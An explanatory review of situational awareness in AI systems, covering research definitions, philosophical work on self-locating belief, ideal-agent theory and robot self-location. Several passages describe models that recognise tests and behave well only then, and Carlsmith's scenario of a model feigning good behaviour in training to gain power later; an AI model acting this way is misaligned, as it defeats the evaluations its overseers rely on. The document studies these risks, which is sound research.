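# Situational awareness in AI systems: how a system locates itself and its parts, and whether this knowledge arises in training

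## What situational awareness is and which kinds of knowledge it contains

In AI research, situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, and its ability to act on that knowledge. Researchers mostly use the term for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though it also applies in some form to robots and game-playing programs. It matters for safety because developers test a model before they release it, and a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well then but badly in ordinary use.

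A system can know a great deal about language models and still lack situational awareness. Suppose a model's training text included machine-learning textbooks, AI companies' papers and the code that runs models on servers. The model can explain how a company trains a model, how a data centre serves it to thousands of users at once, and how testers look for dangerous behaviour, but it has never connected any of this with itself. If asked which answers would earn a language model a high mark on a certain safety test, it answers correctly. But it doesn't use this knowledge when it takes the test itself because, as far as its behaviour shows, it has learned these facts as facts about something else. It lacks self-locating knowledge, which is knowledge of which thing in the world one is, and where and when one is. This is also called indexical knowledge, after words such as "I", "here" and "now",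 which refer to different things depending on who says them, where and when.

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text, mostly written by humans. The result is a base model, which continues any text the way its likely author would. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Developers may then train it towards the answers people prefer, using methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), and apply reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward. A base model has therefore been trained on a lot of text about language models but not taught that it is one, while an assistant has normally been taught this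 many times.

### How the definition developed

The term "situational awareness" is older than language models. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey, gives its original sense as perceiving and understanding things in one's surroundings and projecting what they will do next. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, tested this by interrupting simulated air battles to quiz the participants on their location, heading, altitude and weapons, and on the enemy. Some work on AI keeps to this sense. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, counts only a model's grasp of its environment as situational awareness, and puts its grasp of itself under self-awareness. The two categories overlap, since Endsley's questions included the pilot's own location and heading. LessWrong's *Situational Awareness* entry records another use of the term, for how well human institutions understand the state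 of AI.

AI safety took its sense of the term from Ajeya Cotra. Her July 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*, about how a company might lose control of a powerful model, describes a cluster of skills that includes predicting oneself as something distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the outside forces that shaped one, and knowing where one stands with respect to those who have power over one. Cotra placed these skills on a spectrum. At the bottom are computer-controlled characters in video games, which show no awareness of a world beyond the game. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is a little higher. With the right prompt, it would state that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, but it could not consistently predict text that described its own architecture, data and training. Cotra took this as a sign that the knowledge was superficial, because a text predictor that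 could use it would have predicted such text better. Further up are dogs that see the advantage of stealing food while nobody is looking, and schoolchildren who have worked out what their teachers want.

Treating situational awareness as a spectrum usefully allows for degrees, but it also places different kinds of knowledge on one scale, as if they were amounts of the same thing. The dog knows its way around its body and its household, whereas GPT-3 had facts about neural networks.

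Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, treated situational awareness as a single skill with two steps. The model first identifies which of its abstract knowledge is relevant to itself and the context in which it is running, then uses that knowledge to choose its actions. Their examples are knowing which behaviour its supervisors are looking for, that it is a machine-learning system running on physical hardware, and which interface it uses to act on the world. They were mainly concerned with models that use such facts without being asked, and treated correct answers to questions about oneself as a step towards that. In one of their early illustrations, a prompt asked GPT-3.5 for the source code at its own web address. The model invented the code, but made a fairly good guess by having it call a large language model with properties much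 like its own.

Ngo and colleagues also described the skill as testable through behaviour and distinct from awareness as philosophers or psychologists use the word. None of these definitions presupposes consciousness. Here and below, saying that a system "knows" something means only that it carries the information and can use it.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, turned the skill into three conditions. A model is situationally aware if:

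1. it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, about as well as a human engineer in the field does;
2. it can recognise which of these stages it is in at the moment, where the stages differ enough for it to tell;
3. its knowledge under the first two conditions is self-locating.

The third condition was new. Berglund and colleagues illustrated it with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in the newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He does not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could meet the first two conditions and still fail to exploit a safety test whose flaws it could list. Berglund and colleagues judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had at best a weak form of situational awareness and met neither the second condition nor the third.

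The first condition may be too demanding for some purposes. A model that knew no engineering but could always tell tests from real use would not meet this definition, even though testers would worry about such a model.

A year later Laine and colleagues built the Situational Awareness Dataset, a large benchmark for language models. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), their scheme has three components: self-knowledge, awareness of one's environment (such as whether one is in testing or deployment), and the ability to act rationally on both. Ngo and colleagues had already included action in the idea, and the dataset made it possible to score it separately. One kind of item contains an instruction to reply in German if the reader is an AI and in English if not. The model has to apply the description to itself and change its output to match, so reciting facts about AI systems does not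 help. In other tasks, according to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), a model has to report facts about its training, recognise text it generated and identify the setting it is running in.

Later writers have tended to rank such abilities by level. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) builds on Berglund and Laine and lists five "progressive levels": recognising oneself as an AI, telling operational contexts apart, understanding one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs will affect one's own future, and predicting one's own behaviour and limits. There is little reason to expect a system to acquire these abilities in order, although the ranking suggests that it would. For example, a robot that has learned to predict where its arm will go has part of the fifth ability without any of the first.

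Treating situational awareness as one property also makes the evidence hard to interpret. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) weighed studies for and against situational awareness in current models and called the evidence conflicted. Its main criticism was that the studies conflate several things, among them calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), memorisation and true self-modelling. If this is right, some of the conflict is only apparent, because a model can pass a test of one of these and fail a test of another.

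### Taking the concept apart

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might feign good behaviour during training in order to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith draws the simplest distinction, which he adapts from Ricón. He separates general information about the world, including how machine learning works, from a model's self-locating information, meaning what sort of model it is, which laboratory is training it, on what reward signal, and when. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that capable models will absorb huge quantities of general information. He is less sure that they will acquire self-locating information, because internet text contains plenty about language models but much less about the particular model in training, and because it is unclear whether predicting the next word gives a model any reason to form a concept of itself.

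General information about the world makes up what AI researchers call a world model, a representation of how the world is and how it changes. A world model could include every physical fact about the past, present and future and still not specify which part of that world the system is. Whether the system would need to learn another fact to locate itself is an old puzzle about the word "I", but most practical purposes don't require an answer. A decision procedure runs on particular hardware, receives input through certain channels and sends output to certain motors or screens. Self-locating knowledge connects the world model to those particular channels.

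On this description, language models acquire knowledge in an unusual order. An animal learns about its own body and immediate surroundings early and works outwards, whereas a language model starts with a large stock of knowledge that is true no matter who holds it, and learns about itself and its own situation late, if at all.

An AI system often needs to know about its own situation to be useful. Carlsmith gives the example of a robot butler, which must know where its body is so it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so it can schedule appointments, and what it is capable of so it can judge which tasks to accept. He thinks much of this carries over to a software assistant that answers email on someone's computer, and that coding may need less of it. He also leaves open how much of this knowledge a model would need before it could scheme. Even with little of it, a model might reason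 that "whoever it is", it will better achieve its goals if it scores well now and gathers more information later.

A correct statement by a model about itself may not show that it has situational awareness. GPT-4 would produce the sentence "I'm GPT-4, a language model trained by OpenAI", but one can object that it had only memorised a response to questions of that form. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but is wary of relying on it. He argues that if the claim fits into the rest of the model's behaviour as smoothly as real understanding would, then real understanding should be the default hypothesis. The test is then how the model behaves beyond producing the sentence, such as whether its predictions about itself match its predictions about GPT-4.

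Alignment researchers distinguish three abilities that people may have in mind when they call a model self-aware: self-location, self-knowledge in a narrow sense, and introspection.

Self-knowledge in the narrow sense consists of facts about the system, whatever name it goes by: its architecture, its makers, its usual mistakes. A questionnaire can test for it. Introspection is a model's reporting on its own internal states by accessing them rather than inferring them from its visible text. A questionnaire alone cannot establish introspection, because the model might have read the right answers somewhere. The usual solution is to have two models of similar size, with similar training data, predict which exam questions the first will get right. If the first model predicts better even though both had the same outside information, it probably has some inside information too. Self-location is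 the link between what a model believes about the system with its name and what the model does. When the model learns that this system should refuse a certain kind of request, it begins to refuse such requests, but learning a similar fact about a different system does not change its behavior.

Thought experiments can separate all three. A text predictor might have training data with so many studies of its own network that it predicts the results of a scan of itself more accurately than those of a scan of any other model. It has self-knowledge and introspection, but it may still predict text just as it would if the studies were about another network. An office assistant that books flights might act on every fact it learns about itself but have no access to its internal states, because its short, simple tasks never required it. A video game companion whose makers excluded all writing about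 computers from its training might recognize what it is trying to do, and chat more as soon as it hears that the company now rewards long conversations, without knowing what a computer is. These hypothetical systems show that the combinations are conceivable, but finding out which of them training produces takes experiments.

Some of those experiments examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers its network computes as it processes text, rather than its answers. The most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a piece of information can be read from these numbers. To find out whether a model represents the difference between test prompts and ordinary ones, for example, researchers record the activations for many prompts of each kind. They then fit one weight per number so that the weighted sum, *w* · *a* + *b*, is high for test prompts and low for ordinary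 ones, where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Finally, they try the formula on prompts they didn't use for fitting. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt receives a higher sum than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A high score means that the information is present in the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it, or whether the probe detects the intended difference or a correlated one, such as prompt length.

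### Six questions

What a system knows about its own place takes concrete form in the answers to six questions:

- Where is my body? A robot needs to know which moving things in its camera image are its own limbs, and a game-playing program which figure on the screen it controls.
- What are my internal parts doing? For a language model this concerns its own computation, such as whether something has altered its activations.
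- Which words are mine? A conversation reaches a language model as one stretch of text, of which it generated only some.
- Who am I, and when is it? This takes in the model's name, its maker, its training and today's date.
- What machine am I on? An agent that can run commands may be able to find out which computer its own process occupies, and where that computer ends and the network begins.
- Is this a test? The answer decides whether an action will have real effects.

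All six require self-locating knowledge, but they draw on different sources. A system can't learn the date from a joint sensor, or tell from the date whether the emails in an inbox come from real people.

### Four ways of supplying the answers

People often ask whether each of these abilities emerges, meaning that a system acquires it without anyone supplying it. The question has no single answer, because designers can supply self-knowledge in at least four ways, and an ability may come entirely from one of them. This four-way division is a working one made for this report and isn't part of any definition above.

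A system can locate itself and its parts most directly through a sensor or an input label. A robot may have sensors that measure the angle of each joint. Similarly, chat software can wrap each message in markers that show whether the user or the model wrote it. A model that attributes messages correctly may be relying only on these markers.

A second way is to state the facts in the prompt. Companies often put hidden text before each conversation, and this text can include the model's name, its maker and the date. In her talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra guessed that the chatbot Sydney got its instructions this way. She called this less impressive than inferring something from what the model had seen only in training.

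Descriptions in the training data are a third way for a model to gain this knowledge, but the model has to recall and apply them itself. Berglund and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning base models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as the statement that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, without any examples of the chatbots' answers. They then asked a question, named Pangolin as the one to reply, and checked whether the answer came in German. Using facts from training that are absent from the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning. The models failed when trained on 300 identical copies of each description but succeeded with 300 paraphrases of each, and larger models did better. They succeeded only partially when the prompt named just the company that made the chatbot, which required them to combine two facts. As Berglund and colleagues point out, the prompts said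 whose reply to give, so the experiment tested a building block of situational awareness rather than self-location itself.

Carlsmith describes a limit of such data. If a web page contains the sentence "you are a language model now in training at OpenAI", every model that trains on the page receives that sentence, including those at Google. A model therefore cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it is the one described.

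The last way is to make the self-knowledge a training target. In post-training, developers reward a model for accurate statements about itself, so an assistant that gives its own name correctly is doing what it was directly trained to do. A robot's designer does the same by also training the robot to predict its own joint positions.

The Pangolin experiment shows why emergence with respect to the training data and emergence with respect to the training target are separate questions. The German replies were emergent only with respect to the target, because nothing in training had rewarded a reply in German, but the researchers had included the fact behind those replies in the training data. A base model that spoke of itself as a language model would raise the same two questions, since no one would have trained it to do so, yet the text it learned from contains many examples of chatbots describing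 themselves that way.

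## What an agent must know about its own place in order to act

In 1979 the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis argued that someone could know everything in maps and encyclopedias and still not know what to do. Their examples involve shoppers, hikers and gods, but the arguments apply to anything that has to choose an action from a particular position.

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually Perry realised that he was that shopper, and he straightened the sack in his own cart. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped following the trail only when he came to believe what he would express as "I am making a mess".

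Perry calls the "I" in that sentence essential because the explanation of his behaviour fails without it. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if we assume he knew he was John Perry. Likewise, if he had believed that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would still have needed to believe that he was that philosopher. Replacing "I" with "that man" can even have the opposite effect. If Perry had seen himself in a mirror at the end of the aisle and mistaken his reflection for another shopper, he would have believed that that man was making a mess and sped up to catch him.

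The same gap can occur with time and place. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits in his office at noon, and gets up only when he realises that it starts now. A man who wrote a hiking guide is lost beside a lake. He knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake, but not whether this is Gilmore Lake. Perry calls all such self-locating beliefs "locating beliefs". Two lost campers who trust the same guidebook could agree on every sentence in it and still disagree about where they are.

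Perry's solution is to separate what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. People who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state, which leads them to check their own carts, but each has a belief about a different person. An onlooker can share Perry's belief that Perry is making a mess, but is in a different state and so acts differently. The state explains the action, and it must change as the person's situation changes. Rip Van Winkle wakes in the same state he fell asleep in twenty years earlier, so he has many false beliefs, such as that he is a young man.

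Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit, and therefore every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, even though he already knew every fact about the world.

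One objection is that there might be two worlds that differ only in that the gods have traded places, so a god who does not know which god he is does not know which of these worlds is his. Lewis replies that the god may know which world is his and still not know which god he is, because that world has two mountains and, for all he knows, he could be on either.

As Lewis points out, a map without a dot for its own location does not misrepresent the countryside. The traveller has to learn that location from another source.

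### Centred worlds

Lewis represented what the gods lack using an idea that the philosopher W. V. Quine had once defended. Quine considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to be on a roof. Some possible worlds contain one such cat on a roof and another just like it in the dog's jaws, so it is unclear whether the cat wants or fears a world like that. Quine proposed marking a position in each world.

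A centred world is a pair (*w*, *c*), where *w* is a complete world and *c* is a position in it. Quine used a point in space and time for *c*, and Lewis suggested that an inhabitant might work better. An ordinary fact depends only on *w*, but a locating fact, such as "I am on the tallest mountain", can hold for one pair and fail for another with the same *w*. The two gods know which world is *w* but still have two candidates for *c*. An insomniac who knows which night it is, but not whether it is 3:49 yet, has the same problem with time.

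Standard decision theory can handle this with one change: the agent assigns probabilities to centred worlds instead of worlds. It still picks the action *a* with the highest expected value, which is the sum of *P*(*w*, *c*) · *U*(*a*, *w*, *c*) over all pairs of a world *w* and a centre *c*, where *P* is the probability of the pair and *U* is the value of taking the action there.

Suppose a robot has a perfect map of a building with two rooms, A and B, that look the same to its sensors. The exit from A is on the left and the exit from B is on the right, both hidden behind panels that match the walls. An identical robot stands in the other room, so even a map that shows every robot does not help the first robot work out which room it is in. It has enough battery for one attempt to get out.

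There is only one world here, with two possible centres. If the robot gives probability *p* to being in A, going left succeeds with probability *p* and going right with probability 1 − *p*, so its best chance of success is the larger of the two. If nothing favours either room, *p* is 0.5 and the best chance is also 0.5. Choosing at random does not help, because going left with any probability *q* gives 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is always 0.5. A beacon that identifies the room correctly 90 per cent of the time raises the best chance to 0.9, and a legible number on the wall raises it to 1. Adding detail to the map leaves it at 0.5 as long as the rooms still look the same from inside.

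Lewis worked through a similar choice for Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac Perry had invented. Lingens has worked out that he is either on the sixth floor of Stanford's main library, where the way out is down, or on a lower floor of Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. He has read that an amnesiac is lost in each library. Each man may go up or down, so there are four ways the world could turn out. Lingens could be either man in each of them, which makes eight cases. If both men go down, the outcome is good for Lingens if he is at Stanford and bad if he is at Widener. These two cases belong to the same world and differ only in which man Lingens is. A theory that assigned values only to whole worlds would have to give both cases the same value, so it could not guide his choice.

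### The case against the essential indexical

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), deny that these stories show anything special about "I", "here" and "now". Their first argument is that any two names for one thing can produce the failure that Perry noticed. A Roman who does not know that Cicero and Tully are the same man might vote for Cicero and campaign against Tully. If we swap one name for the other in an explanation of his actions, it no longer explains them, though neither name is an indexical. Philosophers have discussed this puzzle since Gottlob Frege raised it in the nineteenth century. On this view, Perry in the supermarket simply failed to recognise one man under two descriptions.

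Cappelen and Dever also offer an account of action without indexicals. An agent's beliefs and goals, all in the third person, give reasons for various actions by various people, and the agent carries out those it can. Suppose Anna believes that a shelf is about to fall on Anna, and wants Anna to be safe. These give a reason for Anna to step aside. Anna's body can do that, so she steps aside without first thinking that she is Anna.

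Others had reached similar conclusions by different arguments. Ruth Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that an agent generally does not need to take account of the relation between an indexical and the thing it refers to, and that the relations it does need are generally of other kinds. Someone reaching for a cup, for example, needs its distance and direction from the hand, which the word "that" does not provide. Ball's *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* examines two ways in which an internal representation might be indexical if thinking is computation over such representations, and rejects both.

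Part of this dispute comes from a misreading of Perry. *The roots of self-awareness* (Anderson and Perlis) quotes a 1995 footnote in which he explains that indexicals had seemed to him essential to expressing certain thoughts, and that some readers wrongly took him to mean that nobody could have those thoughts without them. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry restated what he had meant and maintained that some indexicals are essential in this sense.

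The comparison with Cicero is also imperfect. The voter's problem disappears once somebody tells him that Cicero is Tully, but the two gods already know every identity of that kind and still don't know which god they are. Puzzles about names usually involve one person who thinks of the same thing in two ways, whereas Perry's campers are two people with the same third-person beliefs. They can agree on every sentence in the guidebook and want the same thing, yet set off in different directions.

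Cappelen and Dever can answer that the two people differ in what they are able to do. This works for Anna, since her body can move only Anna. It does not work for the robot with the map, which believes that the robot in room A should go left and the robot in room B should go right. Its motors can do either, so its abilities do not determine which way it should go. Their account therefore works only when an agent's hardware picks out the right action. They may well be right that no special word or type of thought is necessary, but something still has to connect the information to the right position.

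### What the wiring can hold

That connection can lie entirely outside an agent's representations. In "Thought without Representation" (1986), Perry imagined a small, isolated community in Z-land whose members talk only about the weather there. When one of them sees rain and picks up an umbrella, the thought behind the action concerns Z-land, though no part of the thought stands for Z-land. A thermostat is a simpler case. Because its wiring connects a sensor and a heater in the same room, it can regulate that room's temperature without representing the room or itself.

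A thermostat relies on its wiring to heat the right room, and it cannot detect a mistake in that wiring. If an electrician swaps the heater cables between two rooms, the thermostat in the cold room will keep heating the warm one, and neither thermostat has an internal state that could represent the error.

Anderson and Perlis looked at what else a system needs when wiring is not enough. In their example, a robot called JP-B4 sees oil on the floor. It should go to the repair shop if the leak is its own, but not if the leak belongs to another robot, KQ-C5. The belief "I am leaking oil" would not get JP-B4 to the shop if its repair program takes the name of a leaking robot, finds that robot, grabs it and tows it there. Given the name "I", the program would search for a robot called I and report that it could not find one.

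Now suppose that a programmer adds a rule: if the name is "JP-B4", drive to the shop. The belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" then sends the robot for repair without any "I" among its internal symbols. The robot could even use the word "I" perfectly in conversation, by translating to and from "JP-B4", although the word has no direct effect on its movements. Anderson and Perlis conclude that the word is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting on information about oneself. A symbol represents an agent to itself, on their definition, if:

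1. the agent uses the symbol to represent something;
2. the symbol does represent the agent;
3. whenever the agent directs an action at whatever the symbol represents, the action is in fact directed at the agent.

The description "the only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two conditions for Perry but not the third, because deciding to stop that philosopher would not have made Perry himself stop.

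The robot still needs a way to file information under the right symbol. If JP-B4 had to recognise itself by a description, it would first have to know that the description applied to it, which is the original problem again. Anderson and Perlis avoid this regress through the robot's design. JP-B4's joint-angle sensors measure only its own joints, so their readings can go straight into the file for "JP-B4" without the robot having to decide whose they are. For vision, engineers can put the robot at the origin of the coordinates in which it locates objects, and add a rule that whatever object contains the origin is JP-B4. This is harder with a movable camera, because the system must first know how the camera is positioned relative to the body. In these cases the designers supply the self-location, but some robots can pick out their own bodies by moving and watching what changes.

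An agent needs an explicit representation of itself when it receives information about itself and other agents through one channel. Anderson and Perlis imagine search-and-rescue robots that share all their perceptions and beliefs. One is on a railway line with a train approaching, and another must stay still to avoid a tiger. If the robots pool these beliefs without recording whose they are, the first may stay still in front of the train while the second runs from the tiger. Each robot has to tag the beliefs by owner and treat one of the tags as its own.

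An agent also needs a representation of itself when it makes plans that include itself. To decide whether it or KQ-C5 should take a job, JP-B4 has to compare the two on the same terms, such as where each one is, what it can lift and whether it will still be working tomorrow. A fixed connection from its sensors to its wheels doesn't give the robot any facts about itself to compare. A representation also becomes useful when that connection may change, as with the swapped cables, because an agent must have a belief about where it is before it can correct that belief.

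An agent does not need to represent facts about itself that its construction keeps constant. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, discusses a soldier who loses his memory in battle. He may not know his own name, but if he burns his hand he does not need to find out whose hand it is before pulling it away. A language model's construction keeps fewer such facts constant than a body's does. Companies run many copies of the same trained network at once, so nothing in the network can determine which copy is handling which conversation. Each copy has to get that information from its input.

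### An ideal agent outside its own world

Theories of ideal agents have also mostly relied on fixed input and output connections, rather than the agent's own knowledge, to settle where the agent is. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could turn its sequence of actions into a sequence of observations and rewards, and gives each one a weight of 2 to the power −*L*, where *L* is the program's length in bits. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has received so far and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. Theorists use AIXI as a standard of comparison, but no computer could run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs and could not always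 tell whether one would ever finish.

Each of these programs receives its actions from outside. A program may describe a robot whose arm moves when an action arrives, but it does not include the process that chose the action. AIXI's world model therefore does not include AIXI as the thing choosing the actions. AIXI could learn that dropping an anvil on a certain computer destroys the computer, but it cannot represent that this would end its own choices, because every program it considers accepts actions forever.

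AIXI does locate its inputs in a limited way. A program that predicts what one camera in a building will record must describe the building and specify which camera to report. Picking out one of *N* similar cameras takes roughly log₂ *N* bits, which lowers the program's weight by a factor of about *N*. For two identical rooms this is one bit, so each room gets half the weight, as in the robot example. In effect, the program describes a centred world, but the centre is where the observations come from, which need not be where the computation takes place.

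An agent that keeps its description of the physical world separate from its inputs faces the bridge problem, because the description is about objects, wires and voltages, while the inputs are numbers. It needs a bridge hypothesis to connect the two, for example that the first number is 1 exactly when a particular wire in a particular camera carries a current. It needs another to connect its chosen actions to particular motors. AIXI has no separate bridge hypothesis, because each program it considers covers the whole path from actions to observations. An agent with a separate one can revise it when someone moves the camera or replaces the motor, without relearning the rest of its physics.

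*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) bases a research programme on this contrast between agents inside and outside their environments. It describes Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it, and Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Alexei can in principle hold a complete model of the game in his head. Emmy is smaller than her world and made of the same materials, so her model of it must be incomplete and must account for her own reasoning and for damage to it.

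Work in 2025 brought such agents closer to AIXI's mathematics. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter formalized several failures that researchers had long attributed to AIXI and proved that they occur, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions along with its observations. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues developed agents that also predict their own future actions and so treat their own behaviour as uncertain. This helps them reason about other agents that run similar algorithms. However, an agent's prediction of its own actions does not by itself specify which machine is performing them.

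### Whether a capable agent must locate itself

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that every sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model. Whether such an agent must also represent its own place in that world depends on what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators. In the theorem, it means an estimate of the probability *P* that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, for every combination of the three.

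They consider agents that can pursue a wide range of goals, including sequences of up to *n* subgoals, and that succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem shows that a researcher who can only watch which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can recover each probability with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The researcher offers the agent a series of bets, each a choice between two goals. Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 70 per cent of the time. The agent can aim to turn left first and then have the door open on at most *k* of ten pushes, or to turn right first and then have it open on more than *k*. An ideal agent turns right when *k* is 6 and left when *k* is 7, because it should expect about seven openings. The value of *k* at which it switches therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the door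 opens. Longer sequences give more precise estimates. With δ at 0.1, the error for this door is guaranteed to be at most about 0.23 for sequences of ten subgoals and about 0.07 for a hundred.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. A second theorem shows that nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from the choices of agents that pursue only goals one step away.

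In the main theorem, the agent always sees the complete state of its environment. For the robot with the map, the state would include which room it was in, so the robot would receive its location as an input. The researcher recovers a model of what happens when this agent takes each action. This model may contain a kind of location. If the state lists the positions of three robots and "left" only ever moves the second one, the model shows which robot the agent controls. But the agent may have no symbol for that robot as itself, just as the thermostat has none for its room. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what an agent knows about its environment or whether it uses the model to plan.

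*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that do not see the complete state and may choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The theorem holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent could never tell where it was, but its choices would still reveal how its world works. This is possible because, for the goals used in the proof, moving at random after the first action works as well as any other strategy. The agent has unlimited time and will eventually make the required visits. Its only real decision is which of two goals is more likely to come about that way. Cifuentes points out that the agent can then achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. A world model of this kind therefore does not imply self-location, explicit or otherwise.

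Cifuentes also gives an example in which two states look identical but require different actions to reach a third. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action can never reach the third state from one of them, but an agent that acts at random eventually will. With unlimited attempts, an agent can therefore succeed by acting randomly, without knowing which state it is in. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if agents also had to reach their goals quickly.

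A time limit also makes location matter in the two-room example. Suppose the robot gets one attempt, starts in either room with equal probability, and succeeds more than half the time. Its success rate is half the chance that it goes left in room A plus half the chance that it goes right in room B. This exceeds 0.5 only if the robot goes left more often in A than in B, so its actions must depend on which room it is in. It might do this through a belief about its location or through a sensor wired directly to its wheels, and we cannot tell which from the success rate alone.

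## How robots and game-playing programs find their own bodies

A person with closed eyes can usually tell whether their arm is bent or straight. This sense of where one's body parts are and how they are moving is called proprioception. Much of it comes from muscle spindles, receptors that register how long a muscle is and how fast it is stretching. The sense can be wrong, as when vibrating a tendon makes a still arm seem to move. But Geiping (2026) points out in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that people can check it by looking, and learn to calibrate it that way. People also rarely wonder whose arm they sense is bent, because the nerve from a spindle carries signals from a muscle in their own body.

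Jonathan Cole and Jacques Paillard (1995), in *Living without Touch and Peripheral Information about Body Position and Movement*, described two patients, IW and GL, who had lost touch and proprioception over most of their bodies through illness, although the nerves that drive the muscles still worked. IW was 19 when he lost both senses below the neck. At first he could not sit up, and his limbs moved unintentionally when he wasn't looking at them. Over many months he learned to sit, stand and walk again by watching his body and planning each movement. If the lights went out while he was standing, he fell. GL, whose loss extended up to her lower face, used a wheelchair.

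Both patients still knew which body was theirs, but they could no longer tell where its parts were without looking. IW had to concentrate constantly to make up for this with sight.

Engineers usually give a robot a sense of its own body by putting a sensor in each joint. According to Geiping, some robots use these readings to infer properties of their bodies and of the ground that no sensor measures directly, and some fall back on them when vision becomes unreliable. A robot that works from a camera image has more trouble picking out its own body, because its arm is one object among others in the image. A game-playing program has the same problem with the figure it controls.

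### Finding a body by moving it

The basic way for a system to find its body is to act, watch what changes, and pick the candidate whose movement matches the command. Suppose a screen shows four identical figures. One obeys the player's keys, and the other three each move up, down, left or right at random. The player sees the whole screen, so in the previous section's terms it knows the world but not which of four possible centres is its own.

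The player picks one figure to watch and starts pressing keys. At first the odds that this figure is its own are 1 to 3. Its own figure would match every command, while any other figure matches by luck one time in four, so each match multiplies the odds by four. After *n* matches in a row, the probability that the player has picked the right figure is

1 / (1 + 3 · (1/4)ⁿ).

The probability that a figure is the player's own is 0.57 after it matches the player's move once, 0.84 after two matches and 0.96 after three. A player that can watch all four figures at once does better. If it rules out each figure at its first mismatch and then guesses among those left, it will be right 91 per cent of the time after two moves and 98 per cent after three.

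The player also learns more by pressing a key for a move that the other figures seldom make. If the others go right half the time, a match on "right" only doubles the odds that a figure is the player's own, and three such matches raise the probability to 0.73. The player should avoid pressing the same key repeatedly in a game where another figure may be walking that way.

Controls sometimes fail. If one command in ten fails to move the player's own figure as intended, a rule that drops figures at the first mismatch will sometimes drop it. Keeping a probability for each figure is safer. If a failed command moves the player's figure in some other direction, each match multiplies the odds that a figure is the player's by 3.6, and each mismatch divides them by 7.5.

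The procedure finds anything that moves with the commands, even if it isn't part of a body, such as a shadow, a reflection or a stick in a robot's gripper. People can make a related mistake. In *Rubber Hands 'Feel' Touch That Eyes See* (1998), Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each participant's hand and stroked it in time with a visible rubber one. Many participants came to feel that the rubber hand was theirs. They were misled by a match between sight and touch rather than between commands and movement.

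### Games with several possible selves

De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2023), in *Self-orienting in human and machine learning*, turned this problem into a set of simple video games and gave them to 124 people. In the basic layout, as described in the blog post *AI Struggles To Match The Flexibility Of Human Thought*, the screen shows four red squares, and the player has to bring the only one that responds to them to a goal. Each version adds an obstacle to finding the right square. In the harder versions, the keys can change their effects or control can pass to another square, so a player who has found the right square has to notice the change and search again.

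People played almost optimally. Well-known reinforcement learning algorithms for neural networks, which can master much more complex games, fell far short of the optimum and did worse than people in all four games. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people do well in new settings partly because they work out which thing they are before planning a route.

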